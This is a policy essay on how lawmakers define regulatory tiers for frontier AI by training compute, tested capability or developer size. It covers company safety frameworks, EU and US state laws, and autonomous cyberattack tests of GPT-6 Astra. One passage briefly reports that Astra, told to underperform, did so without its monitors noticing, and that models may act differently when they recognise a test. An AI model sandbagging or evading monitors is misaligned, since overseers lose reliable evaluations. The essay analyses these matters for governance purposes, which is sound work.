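Training compute can also understate what a model can do when it is released. It omits inference compute, the computation a model uses when it runs. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before they answer, improved on some science and mathematics benchmarks by as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. The total usually also omits the computation that went into a stronger model whose outputs the new one learned from, and sometimes the computation that went into existing models a developer builds on.

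These effects matter less for the leading models than for those behind them. Learning from a stronger model lets a developer match an ability with less compute, but someone has to train the stronger model first. Extra inference compute is an exception because the leading companies use it too, and they can increase it after release without changing the weights. Monitoring it would require overseeing models in use.

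Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted. *Beyond Training* reports her argument that thresholds leave out improvements made when a model is used, and that they depend on a stable link between training compute and capability that the evidence does not support. She also disputes that risk always rises with compute, since some of it comes from how people deploy a model. If she is right, a model above the threshold may be less dangerous than one below it, and changing the number would not fix this.

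Defenders of thresholds have mostly responded by proposing a more limited role for them. Heim and Koessler, as described earlier, want compute only as an initial filter that leads to closer examination. Pistillo and colleagues, whom *Beyond Training* places between the two camps, accept thresholds as practical but also want capability tests and monitoring after release. Belfield (2024) instead defends thresholds on timing in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Belfield agrees that a rule based on capability would be more direct, but points out that governments often learn what a model can do only after training or even release, when someone may already have stolen it.

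Hooker's argument about measurement is stronger than her critics'. The estimates above imply that the meaning of 10^25 FLOP changes every year by a factor no one can determine precisely, and GPT-5 clearly shows that a company can improve its flagship model while using less training compute. Her critics are more convincing about early warning, because replacing the compute threshold for that purpose would require a measure that works before a model exists. Her objection therefore applies more strongly to the EU's rule, which imposes a duty to reduce risks, than to a rule that only requires notification.

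### Ways to set a threshold that lasts

Lawmakers can leave a compute threshold fixed, raise it on a schedule, tie it to the largest training run, or instead define the tier by how far a model is behind the best one. These options differ in how they treat a model that stays the same while others advance, such as one trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP when the largest run used 10^26.

Under a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a model trained with more compute than that stays in the tier for as long as it is on the market. Companies can plan around such a rule, and a model's treatment does not depend on what competitors do, but the tier gradually fills with models that are no longer advanced. In the EU, an ageing model can still leave the tier if its provider rebuts the presumption that it has high-impact capabilities.

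A scheduled rise would release the model automatically. If the threshold started at 10^25 and tripled every year, it would pass 4 × 10^25 after about 15 months. Belfield says the American threshold of 10^26 was intended to rise over time so that it affected only a small number of frontier systems. But legislators have to guess in advance how fast training runs will grow. If companies shift their spending to post-training or inference, a threshold on a steep schedule could exceed the training compute of every model on the market.

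Kumar and Manning's "frontier-connected" threshold instead follows the actual growth in training compute. One version would cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. They forecast that it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year (last column). That would be a steady workload for a regulator, although the range runs from 6 to 35. If the largest run grew fivefold a year, the threshold would rise above the example model's training compute after about ten months.

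Whether the model then leaves the tier depends on when the law applies the test. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could set the comparison every three months for models trained in the next period, but this does not cover older models. Epoch AI labels a model "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute at its release, so the model keeps the label permanently. Old models could leave the tier only if the law required them to be tested again.

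A relative threshold also makes every company's status depend on one competitor. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, Grok-3 would set the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25, and 6 of the 25 models with numerical estimates would be above it. Without Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 would set it at 1.5 × 10^25, and 18 models would be above it. A single training run, whose size outsiders can only estimate, would therefore determine whether a dozen other models fall above the threshold. The regulator could get the run's size from confidential notifications, but once it published the threshold, anyone could multiply it by ten to find that size.

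In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) drop compute from the definition. They propose independent audits of companies with "frontier" systems, meaning general-purpose systems that perform at least as well as the best ones did a year earlier. If the example model was the best in the world when it came out, it would stop being frontier one year after a better one appeared. Of these definitions, only this one covers a small, cheap model as soon as it performs well enough, so it stays current both as compute requirements fall and as training runs grow.

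A threshold based on performance can't be applied until there is a model to test, and it needs an agreed measure of performance. The choice of measure can change the ranking even among the leading models. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks but behind it on software engineering. A model could be two years behind the best models in one subject and level with them in another, and the second subject might be the one that worries the regulator.

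Every rule that exempts ageing models assumes that a model matters less once others have overtaken it. This is partly true, because anyone looking for help with an attack will prefer newer models, and defenders can use them too. But the old model can still do whatever it could do when it was released. If it could help a novice make a biological weapon in 2025, the regulator has no reason to relax in 2028 merely because 15 other models are better at it. Kumar and Manning leave open whether risk depends on the absolute amount of compute or on the distance from the frontier. It probably depends on both. If so, a moving threshold suits duties meant to uncover the unknown abilities of the newest models, while protection against a known danger needs a standard that does not rise over time.

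### The EU's unfinished revision

Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. It does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. Algorithmic improvements are an argument for lowering it, whereas cheaper hardware brings more companies above the existing threshold and is usually an argument for raising it.

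Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, for the news service MLex, that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The French company Mistral is the only EU-based developer on Epoch AI's list. Its two entries, at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, would fall below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, as would nearly all the other models with numerical estimates. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported revising the threshold, but together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already lets providers contest their classification, so these experts presumably wanted a more workable procedure.

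In July 2025 the Commission, which can change the compute threshold on its own, preferred to keep that question separate from its wider plan to simplify EU digital rules, and it promised to brief the member states at a meeting on 18 September. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal note, seen by MLex, that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. The same note lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk, which the Act uses to reach dangerous models that the threshold misses.

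By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to updating its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although experts and governments had urged it to (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *Beyond Training*, published that September, lists the threshold as still in force. It is unclear whether the review has produced a draft, or whether any new figure would come with a rule for revising it.

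## Tiers set by tested capability

Tiers can be based on direct tests of what a model can do, rather than on training compute, which is a proxy. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define capability thresholds as predefined model capabilities at which additional safety measures are deemed necessary. In cybersecurity, the threshold might be the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. Models that can do this belong to a higher tier, however much compute their training used.

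### Scores, capabilities and risks

A benchmark score is the share of a set of tasks that a model completes. It becomes a threshold only when someone decides which score matters and what must happen when a model reaches it. The security-testing company Irregular ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite. OpenAI still put Astra in its highest cyber tier. A model that fails most hard tasks can be very dangerous, because an attacker needs only one way into a system.

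Astra also did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, as did its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol (17% against 15%). The labels evidently don't match how difficult the tasks are for these models, so a rule that set its threshold at "solves most Medium tasks" would rely on an order of difficulty that doesn't hold for them.

A risk threshold, by contrast, limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Under American aviation rules, failures that prevent continued safe flight should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they concern the harm itself and allow the same unit for cyberattacks and biological weapons.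 But AI risk is difficult to estimate, and a company that has to stay below a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a government accepts a model adding at most €50 million a year to the damage criminals do to hospitals. If 1,000 criminal groups each use the model to attempt one attack a year, and a successful attack costs €5 million, the model may raise each attempt's chance of success by at most one percentage point (1,000 × 0.01 × €5 million = €50 million). Someone then has to work out which test result corresponds to that increase. If a model that breaks into a certain practice network in half of its attempts would add one point, that success rate becomes the capability threshold. If only 100 groups could get access to the model, the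 permitted increase would be ten points and the threshold could be higher.

The arithmetic is easy, but hardly any data connects a model's success on a practice network with success against a real target such as a hospital. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and gave little attention to how likely that harm was. Setting a threshold this way can make it too strict.

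### How three companies draw the line

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published policies based on capability.

Anthropic's scheme used AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with its own set of safeguards. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model with ASL-2 safeguards if the model's abilities were far enough below the next threshold. If the model had passed that threshold, Anthropic first had to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place, which included stronger protection of the weights against theft and stronger barriers to weapons-related use. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and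 use biological or chemical weapons. To test for it, Anthropic compared plans made by people who had the model's help with plans made by people who had only the internet. The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the final decision. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had not confirmed this.

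This difficulty persisted. Anthropic promised separate reports on the risk of sabotage by any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely solely on its capability assessments. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in February 2026. Its main parts are a safety roadmap and regular, externally reviewed risk reports, with notes on the safety levels in an appendix. AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports* lists trouble determining when models cross the thresholds among the lessons Anthropic drew from the policy's first two and a half years. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical reading, the blogger thezvi identifies flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle.

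Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm if the company did nothing to prevent it. In the February 2025 version, one cyber level covered models that could cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. Early-warning tests are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a level, and internal councils review the response. A model that reaches one needs tighter security for its weights, and before general release the company must document its case that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) later narrowed the definitions to the threats that warrant the strictest governance. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains.

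OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels: High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership has the final say, as AiNews reported.

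OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which makes a model Critical for cybersecurity. The first is that the model can, without human intervention, find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks that use them. The second is that it can devise and carry out a complete, novel cyberattack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

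### Classifying GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. In August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical, making it the first model to reach that level.

As evidence, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and in the process found and used two flaws nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that took over the computer when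 the browser opened a file, and in the operating system it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence of ability, but how the rule applies is open to some argument. The published examples cover a browser engine, a browser and an operating system, while the condition about unknown flaws refers to "many" critical systems and all levels of severity. OpenAI does not say how many systems are enough.

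The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since provided outside evidence on the condition about complete attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports a test on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to break into without help. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Experts had reviewed its security design, and it had no weak route planted by the testers, unlike AISI's earlier range.

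In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer model, succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost of a successful run was about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Luck is unlikely to explain GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes, because if the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate below 78% would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all of them.

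The conditions matter more than the sample size:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network had automated defences, but no security team was watching it or responding.
- A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, although they had no login details.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.
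- The models had no internet access.

Switching off the safeguards was the right choice for assigning a capability tier, because the tier depends on what the model can do, and someone might steal the weights or get around the safeguards. However, the result overstates what an ordinary customer can do with the public version. OpenAI reserves the more permissive version for approved security users.

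The configuration error is a bigger problem because it in effect gave the models a foothold in the network. The test therefore measured their ability to move through a network better than their ability to get into one. AISI plans to test models with and without a foothold separately. "Hardened target" is also a generous description, since a security team might have noticed the attack and stopped it, and the test had none.

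Even so, the models planned and completed a whole attack from a general goal. AISI also saw them form and test hypotheses and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating. That seems right for the condition about complete attacks, though there is some doubt about how hardened the target was. It remains unclear from the test whether the models can find unknown flaws in many real critical systems, but meeting either condition is enough for the rating.

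### Late results and missed abilities

Having to wait for a model to test is a particular problem for a tier like Critical, whose safeguards must be in place during development. OpenAI acted on suspicion with Astra, delaying parts of its development for several weeks before settling the rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the protections it added for internal use, including encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of everything it did with software tools, and a behaviour test it had to pass before employees could use it. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company was taking a similar approach one tier down in December 2025, planning as though each new model could be High.

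Treating "cannot rule out" as "yes" also helps when a model fails a test, because a failure proves much less than a success. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, an easier range with 32 steps that would take human experts an estimated 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, the chance of seeing only failures would have been 70% with one run, 34% with three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and below 3% with ten.

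More runs do not help if the set-up limits the model's performance. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, a larger token budget or different prompts. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without its monitors detecting it.

Tests also go out of date. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it. Two models now succeed in every completed run, so the range cannot measure how far a stronger model surpasses them, though it can still show whether a weaker model has caught up.

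### Companies set their own lines

A company's capability thresholds bind it only as tightly as it has written them. OpenAI's first framework had four levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical, and the 2025 revision kept only the top two. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a review of the change, concedes that the lower levels triggered little but argues that they helped outsiders compare models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the same period, objects that OpenAI had not worked out what it would do about a Critical model. OpenAI had to decide in the summer of 2026, when it was already developing such a model.

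The most detailed comparison of these policies is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI. It scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would score 54%.

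| Part of the framework | What the criteria look for | Median score | Score with the best practice of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Ways of finding known and unknown risks, and of modelling how they cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | A stated limit on acceptable risk, turned into measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards specified in advance, and checks that they keep working | 21% | 54% |
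| Risk governance | Clear decision-makers, independent oversight and audit | 20% | 75% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks outside the familiar categories. Phrases such as "may consider" left it unclear whether a company would pause development. Several companies judged their own risk relative to their competitors', which would allow standards to fall across the industry.

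The scores need some caution because Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also changed their frameworks since. SaferAI staff helped to write the risk-management scheme that the criteria come from, so a low score partly reflects how far a framework departs from SaferAI's own view of good practice. The finding about vague thresholds is more reliable than the percentages, because anyone can check it against the companies' wording. That finding also matters more as governments start to rely on these documents. In California, for example, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which gives companies a reason to keep the wording vague.

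EU law also lets the company decide where to draw the line, but requires it to be more explicit. Providers of systemic-risk models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which obliges them to send their frameworks to the AI Office. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a signatory defines "systemic risk tiers" for each systemic risk it identifies, or explains why another criterion suits that risk better. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though the company may add other measures such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. If OpenAI used its own levels as these tiers, Astra would already be at the top of the cyber scale, and the company would have to define a level above Critical.

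The company also has to describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have already reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, with its assumptions. This is sensible because it gives the regulator some of the early warning that tests lack, but recent forecasts of cyber capability have dated quickly. AISI tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A tier that begins at tasks eight times as long as today's is three doublings away, so the forecast would have moved from 24 months to 14. Newer models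 then exceeded the revised estimate too. A forecast under the Code is therefore useful mainly if the company has to update it often.

### Proposals for a common scale

If every company picks its own tests, a regulator cannot easily compare models from different companies. European researchers have proposed a general measure called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues introduced in 2025. It rates how demanding each task is on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of a subject. Levels start at 0, and the most demanding tasks are rated 5 or higher. Testers then plot how often a model succeeds at each level. The model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

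Suppose a model has an ability of 4.2 in logical reasoning and 2.5 in knowledge of chemistry. It will probably fail a task that demands level 4 in both, and this profile shows that chemistry is the weakness, which an average score over many tasks would not. Evaluators can also use the profile to predict how the model will do on tasks nobody has tried. The EU's higher tier covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and regulators could use such profiles to compare a new model with the leaders without relying on compute. But the profiles describe general abilities, and a model can reason very well while knowing little about pathogens, so a regulator worried about biological weapons would still need a specific test.

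*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), from a group convened by the University of Oxford, instead defines tiers by expected harm, with safeguards attached to each tier in advance. It makes five recommendations. Companies should estimate likelihood and severity numerically where they can, and use systematic scenarios where they can't. They should classify a system repeatedly, from before training until after release. They should consider benefits alongside risks once someone can measure both. Their methods should be standardised enough for a regulator to add up the risk from all companies. The assessment should cover the model's likely users and the defences they would face as well as its abilities, with bodies such as AISI supplying information that a company lacks.

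The scenario method defines the top tier by the full occurrence of a chosen disaster and the lower tiers by its partial occurrence. Where even scenarios fail, Caputo and colleagues fall back on capability tiers. They see cybersecurity as the best candidate for numerical tiers, because organisations already report attacks and because small harms should appear before large ones, as models exploit weak systems before hardened ones. The second reason now looks weaker. AISI first saw a model defeat a small, weakly defended network in April 2026, and less than eight months later it reported that a model had defeated a hardened one. That leaves little time to collect data on minor attacks, estimate a trend and use it to set a tier.

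The recommendation to look beyond capability is sound in principle. It matches the advice of Koessler and colleagues, although Schuett co-wrote both documents. For now, a capability threshold with a safety margin is easier to apply and check.

### Compute first, then tests

Koessler and colleagues, like Heim and Koessler, would use compute only to select models for testing and early precautions, and would base each model's further safeguards on the test results. Under such a law, a developer whose estimated training compute exceeds the compute threshold notifies the regulator, secures the weights and agrees on a set of tests. It runs the tests at intervals during training, before release, and whenever it changes the model substantially. A model that stays well below every capability threshold returns to light duties. If a model crosses a threshold, or the tests can't rule out that it does,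 it enters the higher tier. Unlike a tier based on compute alone, this approach spares large but harmless models the heaviest duties.

The share of dangerous models that the design catches is the share above the compute threshold multiplied by the share of those that the tests detect. Suppose 20 models have some dangerous ability, 15 of them are above the threshold, and the tests detect the ability in 80% of the models they examine. The regulator finds 12 of the 20, wrongly clears three, and never tests the other five. Better tests would help only with the three it cleared, while a lower compute threshold would help mainly with the five it never tested.

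Those five are likely to include small general models that owe their ability to better methods or to a larger model's outputs, as well as specialised biological design tools. Among the models that are tested, the design misses those whose danger lies outside the chosen subjects. This is a serious gap because companies do little to look for unfamiliar risks. The design also misses models that become dangerous after the last test, when someone fine-tunes them or connects them to better tools.

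Cheap tests could narrow the first of these gaps. Zero Energy was slow to build but is inexpensive to run. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168, a regulator could give 100 smaller models 12 runs each for about $200,000, though unsuccessful runs might cost more. It could then reserve the expert-led examinations for models that did well and those above the compute threshold. The regulator would still have to know that the smaller models exist and get access to them. Access is easy if the weights are public, but otherwise requires the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand it.

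## Tiers set by the size of the developer

A developer-based tier places duties on a company because of a property such as its revenue or its spending on AI research. A model-based tier places duties on the developer only for models above the threshold. A developer-based tier can instead cover all of a company's frontier work, including models it never releases, research secrets that someone could steal, and the vetting of staff.

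A law can place a company in the tier because it has trained one very large model, and then regulate how the whole company manages risk. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws of roughly this kind, though they also include a revenue test.

### The case for regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that regulators should focus on the five to ten American firms that develop the most powerful systems. Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research towards broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration.

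Their main argument is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security systems. Models can also be dangerous in combination. In one of their examples, a company has a highly autonomous agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own tests, but the two together could pose a serious risk.

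Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks and drug makers. Regulators can approve medicines one at a time because a medicine that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous through anything the manufacturer does later. A failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, which is one reason American law regulates banks largely as institutions. The bank comparison fits a model on the company's own servers well, since its safety depends on constant maintenance. It fits published weights less well, because the company no longer controls them, much as a drug maker no longer controls a medicine that has left the factory.

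A company-based rule also avoids having to define how large an update counts as a new model, which a law requiring reports on each new model would have to do. A regulator could instead require reports at regular intervals and whenever the company makes a decision likely to increase capability substantially. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a tier based on dangerous abilities gives developers a reason not to look for them. This is a serious objection to capability tiers that rely on companies' own tests, and a tier based on spending avoids it.

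They concede that a rule for the largest companies would miss smaller ones if models well behind the frontier became able to help people make biological weapons. They have no very good answer to this beyond heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They still think the leading companies would need their own rules. That seems right, but it means company-based regulation supplements other controls rather than replacing them.

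### The California report's objection

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published three weeks before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, disagrees with it and concludes that generic developer-level thresholds "seem to be generally undesirable". Small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, as DeepSeek did, and even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by number of employees. A size test could also cover a large company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

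The two positions are closer than they look, because the report objects to customary measures of size that ignore how the AI industry works, and Ball and Ramakrishnan want to count spending on AI research instead. Their test would leave out a car maker with a small AI team and include a leading laboratory with few staff. But both kinds of test would miss a developer that builds a powerful model cheaply.

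The report compares four types of threshold, each with a precedent from another field.

| Type of threshold | Precedent | The report's view for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, such as number of employees | Firms with at most 10 employees are partly exempt from keeping US workplace-injury records | Generally undesirable in its generic form |
| Cost, such as training compute | US clean-air permits for plants that can emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | Not to be used alone |
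| Model, such as test results | A limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | Promising, but people disagree on which tests to trust |
| Impact, such as number of users | Stricter EU rules for online platforms with 45 million monthly users | Promising, but developers may lack the data |

The report advises lawmakers to choose a measure by first considering the rule's purpose. Revenue or headcount suits a rule meant to protect start-ups, and test results suit one meant to prevent misuse of a particular ability. The report then advises them to consider how early each measure is available, how easy it is to determine, and whether outsiders can check it. It agrees with Heim and Koessler on training compute, and recommends using it only as a first filter, if at all.

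### What the three state laws require

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026 (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with what *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the third such state law. According to the American Enterprise Institute, all three are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They are so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard.

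SB 53, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a large frontier developer in steps. A "foundation model" is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. It is a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

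Suppose a start-up earns $300 million in 2026 and begins a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations in 2027. It becomes a frontier developer when the run starts. If it earns $600 million in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer in January 2028. The start-up would be a large frontier developer from the start of the run if a company with revenue of $3 billion controlled it.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
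|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for "large" | More than $500 million, with affiliates | Same | Same |
| Duties of every frontier developer | Publish basic facts about each released model; report critical safety incidents; make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; protect whistleblowers | The first three of California's duties | Same as California |
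| Extra duties of large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risk assessments at release; report regularly on risks from internal use | Same, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | Same as California, plus a yearly disclosure statement, a fee and a yearly independent audit |
| Maximum fine for breaking these duties, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

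The New York column follows the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois fines and fees come from the version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Wilson Sonsini confirms that the final law includes the audit duty.

All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. A large developer's framework must explain how the company tests for such risks, secures unreleased weights, and decides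 whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

The duties that cover unreleased models fall mainly on large developers. In California, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. A smaller frontier developer must publish its basic report when it makes a model available to someone else. If it keeps the model in-house, it does not have to publish anything about it, but it must still report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers.

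Smaller frontier developers also face little enforcement. California can't fine them under SB 53 for failing to publish a report or disclose an incident, although an employee can sue over retaliation. The state can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation, but that is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $15 million for a company with $500 million in revenue. Repeated violations would raise the total under SB 53, but a single fine is unlikely to deter a company of this size.

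The advocacy group ARI's more basic objection, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, is that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The state can punish a company for breaking its own framework but not for writing a weak one. Illinois's audits will help establish whether companies do what they promised. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and no financial interest in the company, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor checks compliance with the law, so a company with a vague framework could still get a clean report.

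### Why the laws have a revenue threshold

Earlier American bills set a threshold for the cost of the model instead. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. New York's original RAISE Act also combined these two tests before the state adopted California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A cost threshold exempts inexpensive projects even at rich companies, but it can cover a small company's expensive project, which a revenue threshold would exempt.

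Legislators explained SB 53's size tiers in the bill's opening findings. They wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". This reason does not quite fit the rule, because a smaller company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations may well be at the frontier. Legislators also acknowledged in the findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need more legislation.

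The revenue threshold is nevertheless compatible with the California report, which describes revenue as a suitable test when the aim is to protect start-ups. It applies only to developers that already meet the compute threshold, so a large manufacturer without a frontier model has no duties under the law. This addresses the concern in the report about big companies in other industries, but not the one about small developers with powerful models.

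Revenue is a poor measure of AI activity because investors can finance a laboratory long before it has many customers. A company that spends $2 billion a year on research and earns $50 million would be in the lower tier under a revenue test, but in the upper tier under Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test. Spending is also the better measure if the purpose is to exempt companies that can't afford to comply, since a company with $2 billion for research can pay for a safety framework.

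California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider how early and how simply a developer can tell whether the law covers it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These considerations resemble the California report's practical criteria. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) proposes that Congress have a federal body develop a definition that is based on relevant capabilities and can change as models improve.

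### Proposals for a third tier

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which a bipartisan group introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would add a federal tier above "large". *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a compute threshold of 10^26 operations that officials could adjust by rule. Large developers would have to publish a framework, much as California requires. The very largest would also have to hire independent verifiers, licensed by the Commerce Department, to carry out continuing checks. The bill went to two House committees in July, and it is unclear whether it has advanced since.

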